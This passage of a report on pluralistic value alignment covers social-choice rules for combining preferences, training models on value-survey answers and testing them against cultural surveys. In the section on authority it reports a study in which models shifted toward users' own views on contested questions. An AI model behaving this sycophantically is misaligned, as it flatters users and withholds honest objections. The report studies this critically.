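In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions: it always produces a consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it compares each pair without regard to the other options, and it doesn't let a single person decide everything. A developer can't justify a target just by saying that it follows the public's preferences, because the choice of method may have decided the outcome.

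#### Average

Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, which is why the minority's preference wins in the example. But it only works if a 7 means the same thing to everyone. People who tend to choose the ends of a scale get more influence than people who tend to choose the middle.

Many data sets don't record how strong people's preferences are. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if each person compares only one pair of replies, a population that doesn't care produces the same 50–50 result as one split evenly between two camps with strong opposite views. Two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations, under some assumptions about how people choose.

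Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a reply deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first evaluator pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would stay at 6. People who answered past value surveys had no such reason to exaggerate, but future respondents might do so if they knew their answers would shape a chatbot.

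A minority can also get less from averaging than its size would suggest. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed a way for driverless cars to use the choices of 1.3 million Moral Machine players. It describes each player's priorities as a list of weights for factors such as age and the number of lives, then averages the lists. The car picks the option that scores highest on the averaged weights.

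Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method mathematically for a majority and a minority, each united in its views. They did not rerun it on the players' answers. Let *α* be the minority's share of the population and *θ* the angle between the two groups' priorities, which is 0° if they are identical, 90° if they are unrelated and 180° if they are opposite. The averaged priorities then lie at an angle *φ* from the majority's:

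tan *φ* = *α* sin *θ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *θ*)

When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in a fraction *φ*/*θ* of cases, where *θ* is the angle between the two groups' priorities and *φ* is the angle between the majority's priorities and the combined target. This fraction falls as the groups' priorities move further apart. A minority of 30 per cent gets its way in 26 per cent of disputes if the priorities are unrelated (90°), but in only 13 per cent if they are nearly opposite (150°).

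The result is harsher for the minority if the groups answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can adjust its own report to pull the average back to its true view, so it wins every dispute if the groups ever stop changing their reports. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider following the priorities of one person picked at random, which gives the minority exactly its share but makes the outcome depend heavily on luck. Real groups are less united than the ones in the analysis, so the percentages are only illustrations.

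#### The option least bad for the worst-off group

This rule protects minorities best. In an evenly split population, it tends to find a compromise that neither side hates. But it can also let a tiny group decide the result. Suppose 1 per cent of people rate the trial year 0 and the other two replies 5. The rule then switches from the trial year to taking the job, which nobody rates below 4. Before using the rule, a developer has to decide which groups count and how small they can be.

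Halpern and colleagues describe a milder alternative that multiplies people's ratings instead of adding them. If everyone rates one reply 2, and half the people rate another reply 3 while the other half rate it 1, both replies average 2. Multiplying one rating from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first reply and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so this method favors broad approval without giving every group a veto.

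#### No combination at all

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that different groups could have their own AI systems. The groups could be countries, or researchers could first collect people's judgements and then group those who agree. A split population then doesn't have to settle on one answer, and a minority large enough to have its own system is no longer overruled.

They also list three drawbacks of separate systems: they can divide people unnecessarily, a government that serves a whole country may need a single system, and the systems may conflict. If the daughter's assistant is renting her a flat while her father's is trying to cancel the lease, the family is no closer to resolving its disagreement.

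#### The rule hidden in ordinary training

Developers combine conflicting answers by some rule even if they don't deliberately choose one. According to Halpern and colleagues, under ideal conditions the usual method of learning rewards from people's comparisons ranks replies as the Borda count does. This ranking favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, which can make a model bland. If developers first keep only the majority's preference between each pair of replies, the method instead ranks replies by how many others they beat.

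The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, and chatbots produce many of them. Ten paraphrases of the same advice can change the other replies' scores without adding a new opinion.

Training can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one reply to another, and the model initially gives both equally often. The standard formula converts this preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by *e*<sup>0.41*β*</sup>, where *β* increases with how hard developers push the model towards high rewards. The model then gives the preferred reply 60 per cent of the time if *β* = 1, 88 per cent if *β* = 5, and 98 per cent if *β* = 10.

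### How handling disagreement changed trained models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several such rules on real models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed about its qualities in 85 per cent of cases.

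The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small and medium-sized models on each version. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored how toxic their replies were compared with those of untrained versions:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
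| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 50% more than majority voting did. Requiring full agreement may have worked poorly because it left out most of the replies, leaving little data. The amount of data doesn't explain all the differences, though, because averaging leaves only one rating per reply and still worked almost as well as keeping them all.

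A more likely explanation is that majority voting discards warnings from a minority of raters. If two people are neutral about whether a reply is toxic and a third strongly agrees that it is, the majority verdict is "neutral". Averaging their ratings on a five-point scale gives (3 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3.67, which the researchers would round to 4, or "agree".

The rule for combining ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes was 0.084.

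This is good evidence that handling disagreement differently changes a model. It is weaker evidence that keeping every rating serves minorities better, because Ali and colleagues measured toxicity here, not whether each group's views survived training. The raters also came from only two rich countries. Still, a developer who uses survey data has reason to keep the full spread of answers rather than reduce it to a country score or the most common answer before training.

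### Three forms of target, three questions

Combined answers can serve as a range target, where the AI presents the reasonable answers, a steerable target, where it adopts the values requested, or a distributional target, where it gives each answer as often as people do. Which one works depends on what the user needs from the reply.

#### Autonomy: a job against her parents' wishes

A range target suits the 26-year-old well. The model can give her the case for going, the case for staying and possible compromises, and leave the decision to her. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also stating how much support each answer has, to avoid false balance.

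The choice between counting people and counting countries often matters less here. Deference to elders belongs in the reply whether its support is 63 or 40 per cent. The choice can still matter for views found in only one small country. If 60 per cent of people in country C held a view that nobody in A or B shared, the view would have 20 per cent support if countries count equally, but less than half a per cent if people do.

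Steering models by nationality is riskier. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that models gave Japanese users more group-oriented advice than Japanese answers in the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey supported. The gap was slightly larger without the questions on marriage and gender, so it wasn't confined to those topics. The advice resembled an old stereotype of Japan more than the recent survey answers.

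Accurate survey data can also produce stereotypes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models with invented people, such as "Aarav, a person from India", who hold their country's most common answers. If five such answers each have 60 per cent support and are unrelated, only about 8 per cent of people (0.6<sup>5</sup>) hold all five, so the "typical" person is rare. Real answers are correlated, which raises the figure, but the model would still do better to ask a user how much her parents' approval matters to her.

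Under a distributional target, the advice the woman gets would depend on chance. If the model told 70 per cent of users to obey and 30 per cent to go, a woman who asked twice would get contradictory advice 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Feffer and colleagues discuss choosing one person's priorities at random, and a distributional target would repeat that choice for every reply. This is fair to groups over many conversations, but she has only one decision to make.

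Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, prefer a single reply that reports how opinion is divided. This reply uses the same percentages but gives every user all of them.

#### Authority: a president and a deadlocked parliament

If someone in the Philippines asks whether the president should overrule parliament to get things done, a range target again works best, provided the model separates opinion from law. Whether the constitution allows it is a factual question that doesn't depend on how many people approve.

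A threshold for including views can exclude a view that someone needs. In Greece, only 9 per cent of people approve of a leader unchecked by parliament, so a 10 per cent threshold would exclude that view. A Greek student writing about why people supported the dictatorship of 1967–1974 would need it. A steerable target works well here because the student has asked for a particular perspective and knows that it is one.

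It is different when a model steers towards the user's own politics without being asked. Three-quarters of Filipinos approve of such a leader. If a model agreed with every user, and its Filipino users held the same views as the population, 75 per cent of its answers would be in favour and 25 per cent against. The model would meet a distributional target perfectly, but no user would hear an objection to their own view.

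In a small test reported in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions, and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons. A developer therefore has to look at individual conversations as well as overall percentages.

#### Risk: investing someone's savings

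Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to invest her savings while she spends a month at sea. A range target lets the agent describe both a cautious fund and a risky one, but it doesn't determine how the agent should invest the money once she has left.

A distributional target would be wrong for more users than a target that always follows the majority. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the cautious fund and 20 per cent the risky one. An agent that always chose the cautious fund would be wrong for 20 per cent of its users, while one that chose at random in the same proportions would be wrong for 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Wagner and Abend make the general point that a model copying a spread of answers predicts individual cases less accurately than one that always gives the most likely answer.

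The agent should follow the woman's own wishes and ask, before she leaves, how much she could bear to lose. If it can't ask, the rule about the worst-off is a sensible default, because someone who likes risk would miss some possible gains in a cautious fund, but a cautious person could lose money she needs for rent in a risky one.

### Matching the target to the question

The limits set by human rights apply to every row of this table.

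| Kind of question | Form of target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A personal decision, such as taking a job against one's parents' wishes | Range, then steerable by what the user says about their own values | The user bears most of the consequences and can weigh the reasons, while a nationality says little about one person |
| A political or moral controversy, such as rule by a strong leader | Range, with the level of support for each view | The model doesn't have to decide, and users can hear objections to their own view |
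| A request for a particular group's view, such as how older Nigerians might see a divorce | Steerable, with the group's disagreements included | The user has asked for that perspective, and survey answers can correct stereotypes |
| A simulation of a population, such as a trial run of a questionnaire | Distributional | The researcher needs the spread of answers and will see all of them |
| An action for one user, such as investing savings | Steerable by the user's instructions, with a cautious default | A list of views can't carry out the task, and a random choice ignores the user's wishes |
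| An action that affects many people, such as how a driverless car brakes | None of the three; one public rule | Everyone on the road needs the same predictable behaviour, so somebody accountable has to choose how to combine their views |
| A factual or urgent medical question, such as what to do about chest pain | None of the three; the best evidence | The number of people who believe something doesn't make it true or safe |

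## Training a model on survey answers and checking the result

After choosing a target, a developer first has to find out how far an existing model is from it. The usual way is to give the model a value survey and compare its answers with those of respondents in each country.

### Where current models stand

Early tests found that models' answers leaned towards Western values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, report that in 2023 Atari and colleagues found models' answers closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found GPT models' answers closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

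The tilt has outlasted those models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, put 144 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to eight models, including GPT-5. Each model had to divide 100 per cent among the answer options. The researchers then compared these percentages with the answers in 66 countries:

score = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

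*N* is the number of options and *W* is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four options, its answers would be about 0.3 of a step from Americans' answers and 0.6 from Egyptians'. Its answers were not especially close to China's. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) likewise reports that American values persist in Chinese models.

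A high score can be misleading because the answers of a country with average views will be fairly close to any middling answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as well for Chile (0.895) as for the United States, but the average of all countries' answers was closer to Chile's answers than the model's were.

In June 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. According to investor Tunguz's (2026) summary in *AI Worldviews*, most fell in the self-expression half of the Inglehart–Welzel map but were far apart within it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same position, while two models from DeepSeek lay at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Grok was on the traditional side, away from the other models. A developer therefore can't infer a model's position from its maker or country of origin. *Faithful or evasive?* cites research that similarly found that models grouped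 more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality.

All these scores come from prompts that name no country. Models do much better when asked to describe a particular population. Daryani and her co-authors asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how adults in 40 countries would answer the map's ten questions. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position on the map. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Thailand had the largest error, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst.

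These descriptions are often out of date. In many countries, the models' answers fitted an older survey better than the latest one, with an average lag of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7.0 for Claude. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the movement. Putting the year in the prompt hardly helped. Since the latest survey was several years old, a model's description of a country can easily be more than a decade out of date.

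### Turning survey answers into training data

A model can't learn how to advise a parent from a questionnaire answer such as "obedience: mentioned". *PLURAL*, a Cornell University project, shows how developers can turn such answers into training examples. It starts from the 2017–2022 round of the Integrated Values Survey, which had 156,658 respondents in 92 countries.

The researchers first put related questions back together, such as those on qualities for children, which gave them 59 groups. They kept only groups about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped descriptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and personal beliefs and practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on about 80 per cent. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had judged to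 qualify, then added six after a second look, for a total of 41.

Next, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Simulations showed that 100 people were enough to match that mix, but that is too few to measure opinions precisely. A figure of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten points. In Japan, where 3 per cent of adults named obedience, a sample of 100 would include about three people who did.

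For each respondent and group of survey questions, the researchers gave a language model the person's demographic details and answers. The model wrote five dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers then used a second prompt to expand the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the danger through official channels. With 41 groups of questions and five dilemmas per group, 100 respondents yield 20,500 examples per country. That makes 410,000 in all, although the researchers give the total as about 500,000.

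In a manual check of 50 examples, 98 per cent followed the respondent's answers. The examples had some cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

More seriously, no respondent ever saw these replies. The method assumes that somebody who disapproves of unofficial strikes would want an assistant to argue against joining one, but that person might prefer an assistant that explains the risks and leaves the choice to the worker. The generating models were also instructed to take sides and not to sound neutral, which makes the data a poor fit for a range target.

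The researchers deliberately didn't filter out objectionable values. If a respondent believed that men have more right to a job than women, the data contain arguments for that view. A developer who accepts human rights as a minimum standard would have to remove such examples before training.

The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without the separate reward model used in ordinary RLHF. For each pair, it calculates:

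*p* = *σ*(*β* [ln(*π*(*y*<sub>+</sub>) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub>)) − ln(*π*(*y*<sub>−</sub>) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub>))])

Here *y*<sub>+</sub> is the preferred reply and *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one, *π* is the model's current probability of writing a reply, *π*<sub>0</sub> is its probability before training, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). At the start *π* equals *π*<sub>0</sub>, so *p* is 0.5, and the model is trained to raise it. Suppose the model becomes four times as likely to write the preferred reply and half as likely to write the rejected one. With the project's setting of *β* = 0.1, *p* is *σ*(0.1 × ln 8) = 0.55. That is still far from 1, so training keeps making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

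The researchers trained a separate version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version learned from about 18,000 pairs.

### What the tests of the trained models show

A simple statistical classifier guessed which of the five countries a respondent came from with 89.4 per cent accuracy using the original survey answers and 78.0 per cent using the generated replies, against 20 per cent by chance. The dilemmas therefore preserve much of what distinguishes the countries, which is necessary for training, but neither figure shows that a trained model has learned those differences.

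To test the models themselves, the researchers used GLOBE, the 1990s survey of managers. Each model answered 900 open-ended dilemmas, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores:

| Llama 3.1, tested against India | Error | Change |
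|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from invented Indian characters | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All the Indian pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

India had the largest improvement and Japan had the smallest, 15.7 per cent. The comparison with invented characters is good evidence that real survey answers help, since both sets of 5,000 pairs went through the same process. When the researchers trained two Qwen models on the Brazilian data, the error fell by only 6 to 7 per cent.

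The remaining error is large. The model trained on Indian answers was almost twice as far from India as the five countries are from one another on average (0.494 on the same measure).

Much of the improvement may also not be specific to India. The five trained models differed from one another by only 0.089 on average, 18 per cent of the distance between the real countries. If the Indian and Brazilian versions are about that far apart, the Brazilian version is at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.03 from India. Training on Brazilian answers would then have produced at least three-quarters of the improvement that training on Indian answers did. The models may mostly have learned something that brings them closer to all five countries, such as taking firmer positions.

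The scoring model, GPT-5 Mini, had also written some of the training data. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models, but one of them, DeepSeek-v3.2, had also written training data.

In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared replies from different models. They preferred the survey-trained model's replies to the untrained model's 72 per cent of the time in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. When the other reply came from a model trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of people's choices between replies, they preferred the survey-trained model's 62 per cent of the time in India and 52 per cent in Brazil. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

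The judges' main task was to say which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country, which is a different question from which reply they would want from an assistant. One Japanese judge wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but they personally cared more about individual expression. Judges also answered a question about their own values, but the researchers reported results only for the country question.

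Asking judges what is typical can reward stereotypes. When a model suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion, one judge called it "quintessentially Indian". The suggestion matches an Indian habit, but that is weak evidence that the advice reflects Indian values.

### Telling the model the user's country

Adding "The user is from India" to a prompt takes far less data and computing power than training. In *PLURAL*, this reduced the error against GLOBE by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores didn't help consistently either.

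Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, looked at the wording of such prompts. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic and Egypt. For each prompt they measured how much closer the model's answer came to the country's answers:

gain = *d*(*B*, *H*) − *d*(*R*, *H*)

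*B* is the model's answer in English with no country named, *R* is its answer to the new prompt, *H* is the spread of answers in the country, and *d* is a distance from 0 to 1. The table uses Egypt as the example, but the gains are averages over all 13 combinations.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
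| "I am from Egypt" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three country prompts worked about equally well. The distances started between 0.31 and 0.37, and the largest improvements reduced them by about a fifth. The distances could not have reached zero, because the model had to pick one answer and populations are divided. If 62 per cent of people say yes and 38 per cent say no, the best single answer is still 0.38 away.

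Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country changed its answers by 0.166 on average but brought them only 0.007 closer to that country's answers. Most of the change either brought the answers no closer or moved them further away.

Predictions improved most on religion and other subjects where the differences between countries are obvious. They improved least on trust in institutions and on democracy. They barely improved for Britain, Canada and the United States. For example, GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported, and it overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science.

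Naming a country helped a lot in the study by Daryani and colleagues, which asked models to describe a population. It helped little in *PLURAL*, which asked them for advice after mentioning where the user was from. The results differ because a model can predict roughly what Egyptians would say and still give an Egyptian the same advice it gives everyone else.

That may be the right behaviour. Someone who mentions being from Egypt hasn't asked for the majority's opinion. Predictions are more useful when a user asks for a group's view, or when the model has to judge how a family might react to news.

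Studies disagree on whether prompting a model in a country's own language helps. Liu and colleagues found that translating the prompt brought answers closer to the country's survey answers in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, but the table above shows almost no benefit. Liu's team gave the models worked examples and asked for percentages, while the study in the table asked for a single answer. Such differences in method can easily change the result.

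### How tests of models go wrong

#### Answers that depend on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed the format but not the meaning, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers.

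Omitting a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. When Khan and colleagues made the model choose on a four-point scale, it again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The original ranking clearly depended on the lack of a neutral option, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat nationalities equally in a real decision.

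Newer methods may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Daryani and colleagues cite correlations above 0.96 between the percentages that models gave before and after such changes. But a correlation would still be 1 if every answer rose by the same amount. Reversing the order of the answer options and measuring the size of the change is safer. If that change is as large as the difference between the countries, the test can't tell them apart.

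#### Survey answers that don't match advice

A model might choose "independence" from a list of qualities for children and still tell a parent to be stricter. Researchers can check whether people's survey answers correspond to behaviour, as they have for divorce, but they have to check this separately for models. *Faithful or evasive?* reports warnings against applying human scales to AI without first testing measurement invariance.

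*Values in the Wild* (2025) found that the values Claude expressed in real conversations depended heavily on what people asked for. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up unusually often in relationship advice. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 conversations to compare the values that different Claude models express in different languages. This evidence is closer to what users experience than a questionnaire is, but it reflects the people who happen to use Claude and what they ask.

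The language of a prompt can also change a model's practical advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged a friend's depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist when the same description was in English rather than Chinese, a difference that a test in English alone would have missed.

Some researchers turn survey questions into scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* takes the probability that a model chooses one side of a dilemma and converts it to the survey's scale. A probability of 0.3 becomes 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. But a respondent who answers 4 on abortion isn't saying they would approve of a third of abortions, so the converted probability and the survey answer may not mean the same thing.

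The clearest warning sign is a model that ranks countries or values differently on the questionnaire than in its advice. The developer should then judge the model by its advice, since that is what users will receive.

#### Questions the model has already seen

The World Values Survey publishes its questionnaires and results, so both are probably in models' training data. A model could therefore reproduce the published percentages even if its advice didn't reflect them.

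It's hard to tell how much this affects current scores. If models were reproducing the published tables, naming a survey year should have produced that year's figures, but Daryani's team found that naming one made almost no difference. The models may still have learned roughly what the surveys found from articles about them.

A model that relies on memory should do well on questions in their published wording and noticeably worse on new questions about the same attitude. The unreleased data from the eighth wave allow a better test. Developers can save a model's predictions now and compare them with the results after their release, as long as the model isn't trained further in between.

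If a student asks what Nigerians think about divorce, the model should recall the right survey figure. Recall becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence of how the model will advise a Nigerian couple.

#### Refusals

In the test of country prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest gain when asked for predictions, 0.075, just ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.073. But Gemini gave usable answers to only 79.0 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.4 to 96.7 per cent. If the prompt had gained nothing on the missing questions, the order would reverse:

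Gemini: 0.075 × 0.790 = 0.059

GPT-5.4: 0.073 × 0.967 = 0.071

Gemini refused most often in Arabic, so the missing answers were concentrated in a few countries. Unequal response rates across models or languages are therefore a reason to distrust a ranking. Dropping every question that any model refuses makes the comparison fair but tends to remove the most controversial subjects. The Ghent researchers did this only for questions that a model always refused.

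A refusal on a questionnaire may also be harmless, because a model that won't rate abortion from 1 to 10 may still help a woman think through whether to have one.

#### Caricature

A model can match a country's average answer and still represent nobody there, because an average hides the spread of answers. If half of a country's people score 2 on some value and the other half score 6, a model that always scores 4 matches the average exactly. The test against GLOBE couldn't detect this, because it compared averages and used only each model's most likely reply.

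The training method was at least partly responsible for the flattening. In the generated examples, respondents from the same country differed from one another about as much as they had in the survey, yet the trained models kept only 18 per cent of the differences between countries. A model trained simply to imitate the preferred replies kept 23 per cent after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two.

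Models can also exaggerate differences, as with the overly group-minded advice for Japanese users. To find either problem, a developer can compare the variation in replies with the variation in survey answers, both within a country and between its young and old or religious and secular people. The developer has to check each group separately because errors can cancel out in the total, as Wu and Bodhwani showed with their two mirrored groups.

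### A minimal check

Suppose a developer has trained one model on Japanese survey answers and another on Zimbabwean ones, and wants to know whether the Japanese model is ready for users.

1. Write down the form of the target, the population, the questions and the result that would count as failure before running any test. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, because someone who tries enough formats can find one that gives the desired answer.
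2. Keep some groups of questions out of training and write new dilemmas about them. Success on family duty doesn't guarantee success on trust or risk.
3. Give the same dilemmas to the untrained model, the untrained model with the user's country in the prompt, and the Zimbabwean version. If the Zimbabwean version fits Japan as well as the Japanese one does, training has taught the model nothing specific to Japan.
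4. Reverse the options, reword the questions and add a neutral answer. Ignore any improvement smaller than the changes this causes.
5. Test open-ended advice in Japanese, and have people score a random part of it. The model that wrote the training data shouldn't be the only judge.
6. Report how many questions each model left unanswered, and compare models on the questions they all answered.
7. Compare the spread of replies and the results for separate social groups with the survey, as well as the average.
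8. Look for damage elsewhere. Advice about chest pain shouldn't have become less urgent, and the model shouldn't have started to defend forced marriage or unequal rights to work.
9. Show people in Japan replies to a random selection of real requests, and ask which they would want from an assistant. With one judgement each, about 200 people are enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference of 60 to 40. One of the competing replies should come from an untrained model that first asks users what matters to them. If people like that one at least as much, the developer doesn't need the country-specific training.
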